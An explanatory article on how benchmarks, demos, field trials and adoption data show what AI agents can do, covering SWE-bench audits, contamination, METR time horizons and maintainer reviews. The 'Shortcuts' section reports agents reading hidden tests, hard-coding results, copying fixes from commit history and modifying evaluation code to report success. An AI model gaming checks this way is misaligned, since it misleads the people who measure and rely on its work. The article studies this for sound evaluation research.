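# Benchmarks, demos, field trials and adoption data as evidence of what AI agents can do

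## What does it mean to say that an AI agent can do a job?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a code editor. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent told to "fix this bug" may open dozens of files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again, sometimes continuing for hours before it returns a result. Companies now sell agents for programming, customer service, research and office work, but people disagree sharply about how much of that work agents can do. They cite test scores, launch demonstrations, experiments with working professionals and figures on use inside firms, which often support different conclusions. They disagree partly about the facts, but also to a large extent about what "can" means.

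An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. At each step the model produces text, which can include a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes loops that range from a handful of tool calls to thousands of steps. Anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and the scaffold together, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Changing the scaffold therefore creates, for most practical purposes, a different agent, even if the model stays the same.

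### How a software change reaches its users

Most of the good evidence about agents concerns software, partly because programmers keep detailed records of their work. A bug fix usually starts with an issue, a written report that something in the program is broken. GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, recommends that a developer then create a branch (a separate copy of the code, where mistakes don't affect the main version), make the changes there, and open a pull request, which proposes the changes to the project and links them to the issue. Automatic checks run, typically the project's tests. Reviewers ask questions and request revisions, and some projects require an approving review for every change. Then a maintainer, a person who decides what goes into the project, merges the pull request into the main version.

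Users get the fix only when it is released. The course page *GitHub Flow* teaches students to deploy as soon as they have merged, while many open-source projects collect merged changes for weeks and release them together as a numbered version. So "the agent fixed the bug" might mean that it wrote a plausible patch, that the patch passed the tests, that a maintainer merged it, or that the bug stayed fixed for users.

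### Four claims in one sentence

On its weakest reading, "agents can fix bugs in open-source projects" means that an agent can do this at least once under favourable conditions. One genuine fix proves that claim, even if an engineer chose an easy bug and discarded nine failed attempts. Disproving it is much harder, because however many attempts fail, the next one, with a better prompt, might work. Even a long run of failures can mislead. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in all of a hundred trials, the usual cause is a broken task.

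A reliability claim is about how often an agent succeeds under stated conditions. Evaluators use two measures, which diverge as the number of attempts, k, grows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent fixes a given bug in 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%.

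An average success rate also doesn't show whether failures are predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, took the share of successes p, and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks. Two agents with the same 50% success rate can therefore score 1 and 0, if the first always solves the same half of the tasks and the second solves every task half the time. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, they found that consistency stayed low and that overall reliability improved only a little while accuracy rose a lot. They used just two benchmarks and one scaffold for each, so the size of that gap may not carry over to other work. Still, showing that an agent is unreliable takes repeated runs like these on a fair sample of tasks, because a single failure shows only that the agent isn't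 perfect.

An agent is useful if people get more or better work done with it than without it, which depends on more than the agent's success rate. Suppose a maintainer needs h minutes to fix a bug by hand and r minutes to check an agent's patch, and that the patch is good with probability p. If the patch is bad, the maintainer fixes the bug by hand. Fixing a bug with the agent then takes r + (1 − p)h minutes of the maintainer's time on average, so the agent saves time only when r < ph. For a one-hour bug and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the check has to take less than 54 minutes. A maintainer who must work out how an unfamiliar patch affects the rest of a large program may well need longer than that, in which case a reliable agent makes the work slower. An agent that succeeds only 30% of the time can still reduce the average from 60 minutes to 47 if each check takes five minutes.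 (This calculation leaves out bad patches that the reviewer misses and whatever the maintainer gets done while the agent runs.) The four claims therefore don't form a strict progression, because an agent can be useful without being reliable.

Showing that an agent is not useful requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agent. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines the utility of an AI system as the change it makes in a person's capability to reach a goal in a particular setting. The paper allows two baselines, the person's level before they started using the system and their current level without it. Only the second is strictly a counterfactual, because a developer who worked with an agent for six months also got six months of practice. In the paper's invented example, an organisation must decide whether to give 5,000 engineers a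 coding assistant whose vendor reports an 89% benchmark score and 32% faster ticket completion. The 32% can't be interpreted without knowing the baseline. If the pilot group were volunteers, or the tickets that quarter were easy, some of the speedup would have happened without the assistant.

The last reading is a replacement claim, that an agent can take over all or part of a job from people. An agent may save a maintainer hours every week and still replace nobody, because maintainers also decide whether a reported bug is a bug, which old behaviour other programs depend on, and when to release. Rabanser and colleagues explain part of the gap between usefulness and replacement. A person who reviews the agent's output catches failures before they take effect, but without review every failure goes through. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore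 be acceptable only when a person reviews its work. Their argument concerns single tasks, though, and a job consists of many tasks with someone answerable for the whole. Disputing a replacement claim requires identifying work that still needs a person, or showing what went wrong in a project that removed the person. One piece of work that still needs a person is enough to refute the claim about a whole job, but the agent may still have taken over a share of it, and taking over a share of many jobs can reduce the number of people needed.

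### Where the evidence comes from

A benchmark score comes from a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. The makers collect tasks and write a grader for each, which for code is usually a set of automatic tests. They start the agent in a clean copy of the environment, let it work, and grade what it leaves behind. Results vary from run to run, so careful evaluators run each task several times and average the scores. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, takes its tasks from real issues in open-source projects.

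In a demo, someone, often the agent's seller, picks a task, runs the agent on it and publishes the result as a video, a blog post or a working product. The presenter decides how many attempts to make, how much human help to give, and which attempt to show.

In a field trial, researchers recruit people who do the work for a living and compare what they produce with and without the tool. The strongest version is the randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the tool or which tasks they may use it on. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers. Firms also run randomized trials, called A/B tests, but these often compare two versions of a product and include no group that works without it.

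Adoption data are mostly a by-product of ordinary use. A vendor's servers count users and requests, code-hosting sites record who opened which pull requests and whether a maintainer merged them, and employers survey their staff or publish the share of their code that AI wrote. People choose when to use the tool and for which tasks.

### Two ways a result can miss its target

All of this evidence requires readers to infer what they want to know from what somebody else measured. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting in which researchers found it. A bug-fixing test that rewards agents for looking up the historical fix has poor construct validity. A sound test that uses only small, tidy programs may have poor external validity for anyone who maintains a large, untidy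 one.

τ-bench, a simulated airline help desk in which an agent serves customers played by another language model, has shown both faults. When Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 agents, they found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Once they dropped those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had not changed; the original score had partly measured mistakes in the answer key. The external problem came out when they looked at the 13 sound tasks in which the simulated customer keeps pressing for an exception to the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant the customer something that the rules forbid. Thirteen tasks are few, but a difference of that size matters to an airline whose real customers push back more often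 than the simulated ones.

### What a failure shows

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) takes one of philosophers' competing accounts of what it is for a person to be able to do something and adapts it to language models. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (a prompt, a scaffold, settings for producing text) under which, across many test cases, the model's output reliably succeeds when aiming at the task is the best explanation of that output.

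Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict might be luck, so they require reliability. A wrong verdict in a dark room does not show that he lacks the skill, so they allow the conditions to be varied. If he has seen every vase before and memorised the labels, even a perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. A similar problem arises with language models, whose training data may contain the test. They cite work showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect problems.

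They propose a behavioural test for whether a machine is "trying" to do a task. Its output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. In bug fixing, for example, one could rewrite the issue so that the function should return an empty list instead of raising an error. An agent working on the reported bug will write a different patch, while one reproducing a memorised fix will probably write the old one. Rewording the issue without changing its meaning should not change how the patch behaves, though its exact text may differ.

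Under this definition, success is stronger evidence than failure. Failure under one set of conditions cannot show that an agent is unable to do a task, because the capability requires only that some set of conditions works. The failure may be due to the prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or the grader. This happened in late 2025 with CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Kapoor reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's own scaffold and 78% in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming. According to the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the Claude Code run also cost less, about $87 against more than $150. The team then corrected grading errors, which had penalised tiny rounding differences and valid readings of vague questions,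 and removed one task that could no longer be reproduced. The score rose to 95%. A reader who saw only the first score could easily have concluded that the model was unable to do most of the tasks.

No scaffold was best for every model. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the benchmark team's scaffold and 42% in Claude Code. This fits Harding and Sharadin's argument that a comparison of capabilities should give each model the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions may hold one model back more than another.

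Under this definition, a defender of the model can explain away any failure by claiming that some untried prompt might have worked. The definition sets no limit on how long one must search, and in practice a denial of capability is a judgement that competent people have looked hard enough. The "trying" condition should rule out the opposite abuse, a prompt that contains the answer, because the output is then better explained as copying. But the behavioural test is hard to apply when almost any change to the input matters to the task, and Harding and Sharadin leave to later work the question of how to test systems that contain language models as parts, as agents do.

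They also distinguish a model's general capability from its capability in the setting where people use it. A firm that buys a coding agent usually gets the vendor's scaffold with it and can change little besides the instructions. If that product breaks one build in five, the firm has a problem, even if the model would do better in a scaffold that nobody sells.

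## What does a coding benchmark score measure?

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark whose scores became a standard item in announcements of new AI models. One of its tasks, django-11099, is to fix a bug in Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Django checks that new usernames contain only permitted characters, but an old version accepted names that ended in a line break. It compared each name with a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches at the very end of a text but also just before a final line break. After someone reported the bug, a developer fixed it by changing `$` to `\Z`, which matches only at the very end, on two lines of one file.

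The agent gets the Django code from before the fix and the text of the bug report. It has to find the faulty lines and submit a patch that corrects them, without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For the username bug, such a test could give Django a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, which guards against a patch that fixes the bug by blocking ordinary names too. The agent passes the task only if every test in both sets passes, and nobody reads the patch.

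A score of 81% therefore means that the agent's patches passed all the tests on about 405 of the 500 tasks. Most of the problems with these scores arise because developers wrote the tests to check their own fixes, without expecting anyone to use them to grade AI agents.

### Where the tasks come from

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from pull requests that the maintainers of 12 open-source Python projects had merged. Each pull request had to resolve a reported issue and add or change some tests. This method takes little work because the project supplies the problem, the solution and the tests that grade it, but it produced many unfair tasks. Some tests checked details that the issue never mentioned, some issues allowed several readings, and some tests failed because of the operating system or the version of Python. OpenAI therefore worked with software engineers to review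 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed review as SWE-bench Verified. Ninety-three developers took part, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently.

The surviving tasks are mostly small. The reviewers thought that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) also found that Django alone accounts for nearly half of the tasks and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The tasks are small largely because of how they were selected. A pull request that fixes one clearly described bug and includes its own test is likely to be small, and reviewers who remove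 every vague issue also remove the work of finding out what users want. Even if the tests were perfect, a perfect score would only show that an agent can make small, well-described repairs to famous Python projects.

In 2025 the company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to be a harder test. Its makers looked for longer and more realistic tasks in the history of feature changes in public and private repositories, and published 731 of them. They also chose more varied programs with restrictive licences, according to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026). Such licences may discourage AI companies from training on the code. Models that scored about 70% on Verified scored only about 23% on the public part of Pro.

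### The audit of Verified

By early 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from flaws in the tasks. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found material flaws in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

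The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests so narrow that they fail correct patches. For example, the tests for pylint-4551, a task from the Python code checker Pylint, import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test has run. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests check all three bugs that a developer fixed in the same pull request.

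Since 59.4% of 138 is 82, about 16% of the 500 tasks have flaws of this kind. If no agent could pass those 82, and the other 418 were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and an agent at 81% would have solved 97% of the sound tasks. But agents do pass some of the flawed ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. If 31 of the 405 passes behind an 81% score were on flawed tasks, the agent solved 374 of the sound tasks, or 89%. If it passed all 82 flawed tasks, it solved only 77% of the sound ones. A score of 81% could therefore come from an agent that solves almost all the sound tasks or from one that fails nearly a quarter of them. Any score above 83.6% must include passes on tasks with flawed tests.

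OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so they are not a random sample. Such tasks are especially likely to have over-strict tests, and it would be wrong to apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The 16% is better read as a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks in this round. Since o3 solved those regularly, a patch can pass their tests, but the tests may still accept wrong patches.

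Epoch AI had estimated a lower figure eight months earlier. Brand and Denain took the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 gave an estimate that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the five had solved raised the estimate to 10%. They settled on a range of 5 to 10%. Both teams reviewed tasks that models fail, but OpenAI's team reviewed more than three times as many and rejected a larger share, even though Brand and Denain meant to judge strictly. OpenAI's larger audit deserves more weight, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

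### Models that remember the answers

Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, helps explain how GPT-5.2 solved tasks that were almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a parameter of that name was added to Django around version 4.1. The code, fixes and release notes of these projects are all public, and models are commonly trained on public code.

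OpenAI then checked more systematically by having GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 tried different prompts over 15 turns to draw out what they remembered, while another model checked that it hadn't given too much away. Each of the three could reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the label django-11099, produced the description of the username bug and the corrected pattern, including the `\Z`.

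OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recite, so the experiment proves exposure but doesn't measure how much it raised scores. A model that remembers the username fix could probably have worked it out anyway. Memory matters most where the tests are too narrow, because they require function names that appear in the original patch but not in the issue. That may be why scores kept rising slowly on tasks that a capable programmer unfamiliar with the project could hardly pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other companies to use SWE-Bench Pro.

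### The audit of Pro

OpenAI withdrew that advice within the year, after a second audit, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The announcement is undated, but it came out after mid-June 2026, because The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June. By the time the audit came out, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

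An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each of these, and a researcher then made the final judgement, counting 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Tasks that the filter missed were not reviewed this way, so the true figure may be higher. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, because Codex running GPT-5.5 had scored 31 points on Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, against 64 to 84 on the other tests there. Still, some flaws are hard to dispute. In one task from OpenLibrary, a public book catalogue, the description calls for a single space, but the hidden test passes only with two.

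The auditors sorted the flaws into four kinds. Three of them (over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions) lower scores by failing agents that did what the description asked. The fourth, tests that check too little, raises scores by passing half-finished work. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%.

An agent can pass a task that the engineers considered broken. The best agent's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, and the engineers considered only 482 tasks sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain at most 69 of these passes. On the other 36 or more, the agent guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original solution or found it somewhere. OpenAI's check for contamination had found only rare and milder cases in Pro, and no model could recite a complete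 fix. However, Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models were copying the correct solution from the project's commit history, the record of every change to its code.

### Shortcuts

Copying from the commit history is a shortcut, a way to pass without the skill the benchmark is meant to test. Agents find shortcuts because they can search the web, open any file within reach and run any command. They have found answers in blog posts, read the hidden tests, returned hard-coded results and, as Kirgis and colleagues document, modified the evaluation code to report success. Such behaviour isn't always against the rules. A programmer would be right to use a fix that somebody had already written. An agent that does the same spoils the measurement only when the score is meant to show whether it can fix bugs that nobody has fixed before.

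*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey so far. It audited 2,385 traces, the step-by-step records of agents' runs, from 15 benchmarks. Except where a grader gave points for nothing, it counted a score as misleading only if the records showed that the set-up left a shortcut open, that the shortcut affected the submitted work, and that the grader gave credit for it. A language model, GPT-5.5, proposed each verdict, and a further check compared its citations with the trace, the submission and the grader's output. On 53 traces that people had labelled by hand, the method caught 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of the 12 honest ones, so its counts are more likely too low than too high.

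The results varied widely between benchmarks. On Frontier Science, where a question's source paper may be online, 331 of 494 successful runs (67%) had a misleading score, mostly because the agent had found the paper and copied its solution. On AutoLab, the figure was 24 of 36. One AutoLab task is to discover an efficient sorting procedure, and the agent wrote down a published one. Five groups of traces contained no cases, but four of those groups came from internal test suites that outsiders can't inspect. The audit found 23 cases among 106 traces from SWE-bench Verified and 14 among 130 from SWE-bench Pro. Shao and colleagues had picked those traces because they looked suspicious, so the counts show that shortcuts happen there but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

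Measuring how much a shortcut adds to a score requires the score for the same task with the shortcut closed, which existed for five cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, closing the shortcut lowered the score by between 0.447 and 1.00. In a test built for this purpose, an agent had to work out which variables in a data set cause which others, and the program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. Exploiting that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. In the case where the score fell by 1.00, the grader gave top marks to an empty submission. Because the five cases were selected for having a comparison, they can't show how much shortcuts add to an average benchmark score, but they do show that a shortcut can account for nearly all of a score.

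There are some simple ways to prevent a model from looking up the fix during the test. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off network access and deletes the commits made after the bug report. These steps don't help if the model can reproduce the fix from its training data.

### The scaffold's share of the score

The choice of scaffold affects scores on every agent benchmark, and the change that nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench was an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain report that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1 model with Agentless, but the same model scored 33% in Epoch AI's set-up.

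Part of the difference comes from the tools. SWE-Agent gives the model a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time, an editor that catches basic errors and a search command, and models do better with these than with ordinary shell commands. Part comes from the model's familiarity with the tools, because companies tune their models for particular ones. A model that can't call an unfamiliar tool correctly fails the task without ever working on the bug. In some evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Other scaffolds write several patches and pick the most promising. This costs more to run, and the score no longer reflects ordinary use, in which a person usually sees one attempt.

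Companies also don't all run the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, leaving out tasks that wouldn't run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484 and thinks its omissions hardly affect the scores. Its scaffold had a much larger effect. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, the test environment and the token limits in February 2026, and it now leaves all earlier results out of its main chart. Two "SWE-bench Verified" scores from different sources may therefore differ by ten points or more for reasons unrelated to the models.

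### Measuring in hours of human work

A percentage score depends on how hard the tasks are, so it is difficult to interpret, and it becomes useless once agents solve nearly all of them. METR, the nonprofit that ran the 2025 developer trial, instead measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Each agent then attempts every task six times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

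METR fits a curve to each agent's results. It assumes that ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α reflects how able the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β minutes. The 80% horizon is shorter, and with a β of 0.7, for example, it would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

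The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks. The fifth comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, a member of METR's staff. METR revised the measure on 20 November 2026 after adding tasks that should take people much longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the news site The Information's account of the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

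| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | none reported | Faisal |

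According to the same account, the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole.

A horizon of a week refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. It doesn't mean that the agent can do half of everything that takes a week. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed also had no prior context for each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often need less time.

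The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. In the January version of the suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the length of the rest. In May it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The added tasks extend the range, but their lengths are also at least partly estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the result. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours when METR changed the suite, though the model was the same.

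Two re-analyses from late 2026 support the trend in METR's time horizons more than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated how difficult each task is for AI and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

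A benchmark score also depends on which tasks a program can grade. The November update included work that calls for judgement. On one such task, designing new evaluations for AI models, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' figures. Those ratios are rough, because Naam inferred the METR-style values from another index and because real workloads may include tasks that nobody could complete. But the direction agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

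### What the scores are good for

Many of these problems shrink when two agents are compared on the same tasks in the same set-up. A task that neither can pass lowers both scores equally. Because a program does the grading, a new model can be tested on hundreds of tasks without a human reviewer. Other people can also repeat the run to check the reported score, which few other kinds of evidence about agents allow. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, describes one such check. CAIS tests models on Pro in a single set-up. Before trusting that set-up, it ran GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's own scaffold and reproduced the company's reported figures.

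Small gaps between scores still mean little. If the 500 tasks in Verified were a random sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, a score of 81% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way from sampling alone. Comparing two agents task by task reduces this noise, because both attempt the same tasks. Memory and shortcuts can also skew a comparison, since one model may use them more than another. Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on Artificial Analysis's index when Pro was replaced with a newer benchmark, DeepSWE. That moved it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

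Large changes in score are more informative. The best score on Pro rose by 57 points in eight months. If every task the engineers found faulty had flipped from fail to pass over that time, that would explain 34 of the points. The other 23 would have to come from tasks in which the audit found nothing wrong. Copied solutions may have contributed some of those, but a gain of that size on a fixed set of tasks is hard to get without agents that write more patches that pass. The tests don't check whether a maintainer would merge the patches.

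## Would people accept the work that passes a benchmark?

Maintainers who review a pull request expect the patch not only to pass tests but also to work in cases that nobody tested, leave the rest of the program intact, and follow the project's conventions so that the next person can read it. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench Verified.

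METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models. The oldest model was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub and either accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their own projects. They knew that people had written some of the patches they saw, but not which ones.

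METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged at the time. They accepted only 68% of these. On average they judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details on which maintainers differ. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with accepted patches for 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%, because it did half as well as the human patches.

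After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The human baseline rests on only 47 patches. Because of sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for such patches could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 30 points, so there is a gap, but its size is uncertain. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. Some SWE-bench tests fail correct patches, which would make the maintainers' scores too low. When METR had maintainers review the 31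 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue, and correcting for this barely changed the results.

### Why maintainers rejected the patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches passed the tests without properly fixing the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or did not follow the project's standards.

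The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches show progress that the acceptance rate alone does not. The acceptance rate was almost the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on code quality rather than on the tests. The reasons also show differences between models that the test results don't. Of the patches under review, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests, but GPT-5's code quality was much worse. METR converted the results into 50% time horizons. GPT-5's was 39 minutes based on the tests and 2 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 50 minutes and 8 minutes. These values are imprecise because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length, but a team choosing between the two models would have learned little from their test scores.

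METR had much weaker evidence on whether the gap is widening. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap narrowed on scikit-learn.

### What the maintainers' decisions count against

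METR's results are strong evidence that a buyer can't expect an agent that scores 60% to resolve 60% of the issues in a real project, at least for models of that period. METR suggests that the results also make it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed developers down in its 2025 trial.

These results are poor evidence that the agents couldn't write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback. Human contributors revise their pull requests after reviewers comment on them, and the 47 human patches were the versions that projects eventually merged. METR was therefore comparing first drafts by AI with final drafts by people. METR thinks an agent would probably have fixed many of the quality problems if it had received the comments, or just a page of instructions on the project's style.

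The review was also somewhat artificial. Because the code was an old version, the maintainers couldn't run the automatic checks that normally accompany a pull request, although METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. They may have recognised some human patches, which are part of their projects. If so, the baseline is too high and the adjusted AI scores are too low. In the other direction, METR asked the maintainers not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, which real projects often do. Models have also changed a good deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap should not be subtracted from a score published in late 2026.

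### Experts compare finished work

Most professions have no equivalent of a test suite. A program can't easily check whether a legal memo is sound or a slide deck is good enough to show a client, so benchmarks for this kind of work have relied on human graders.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of them. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, these are the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets or drawings, and a finished product made by a professional. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them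 and used these for its human grading.

To grade a task, another expert from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the finished products without being told who made them. Each comparison takes more than an hour. For the launch, OpenAI ran every model three times on each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and the experts rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons.

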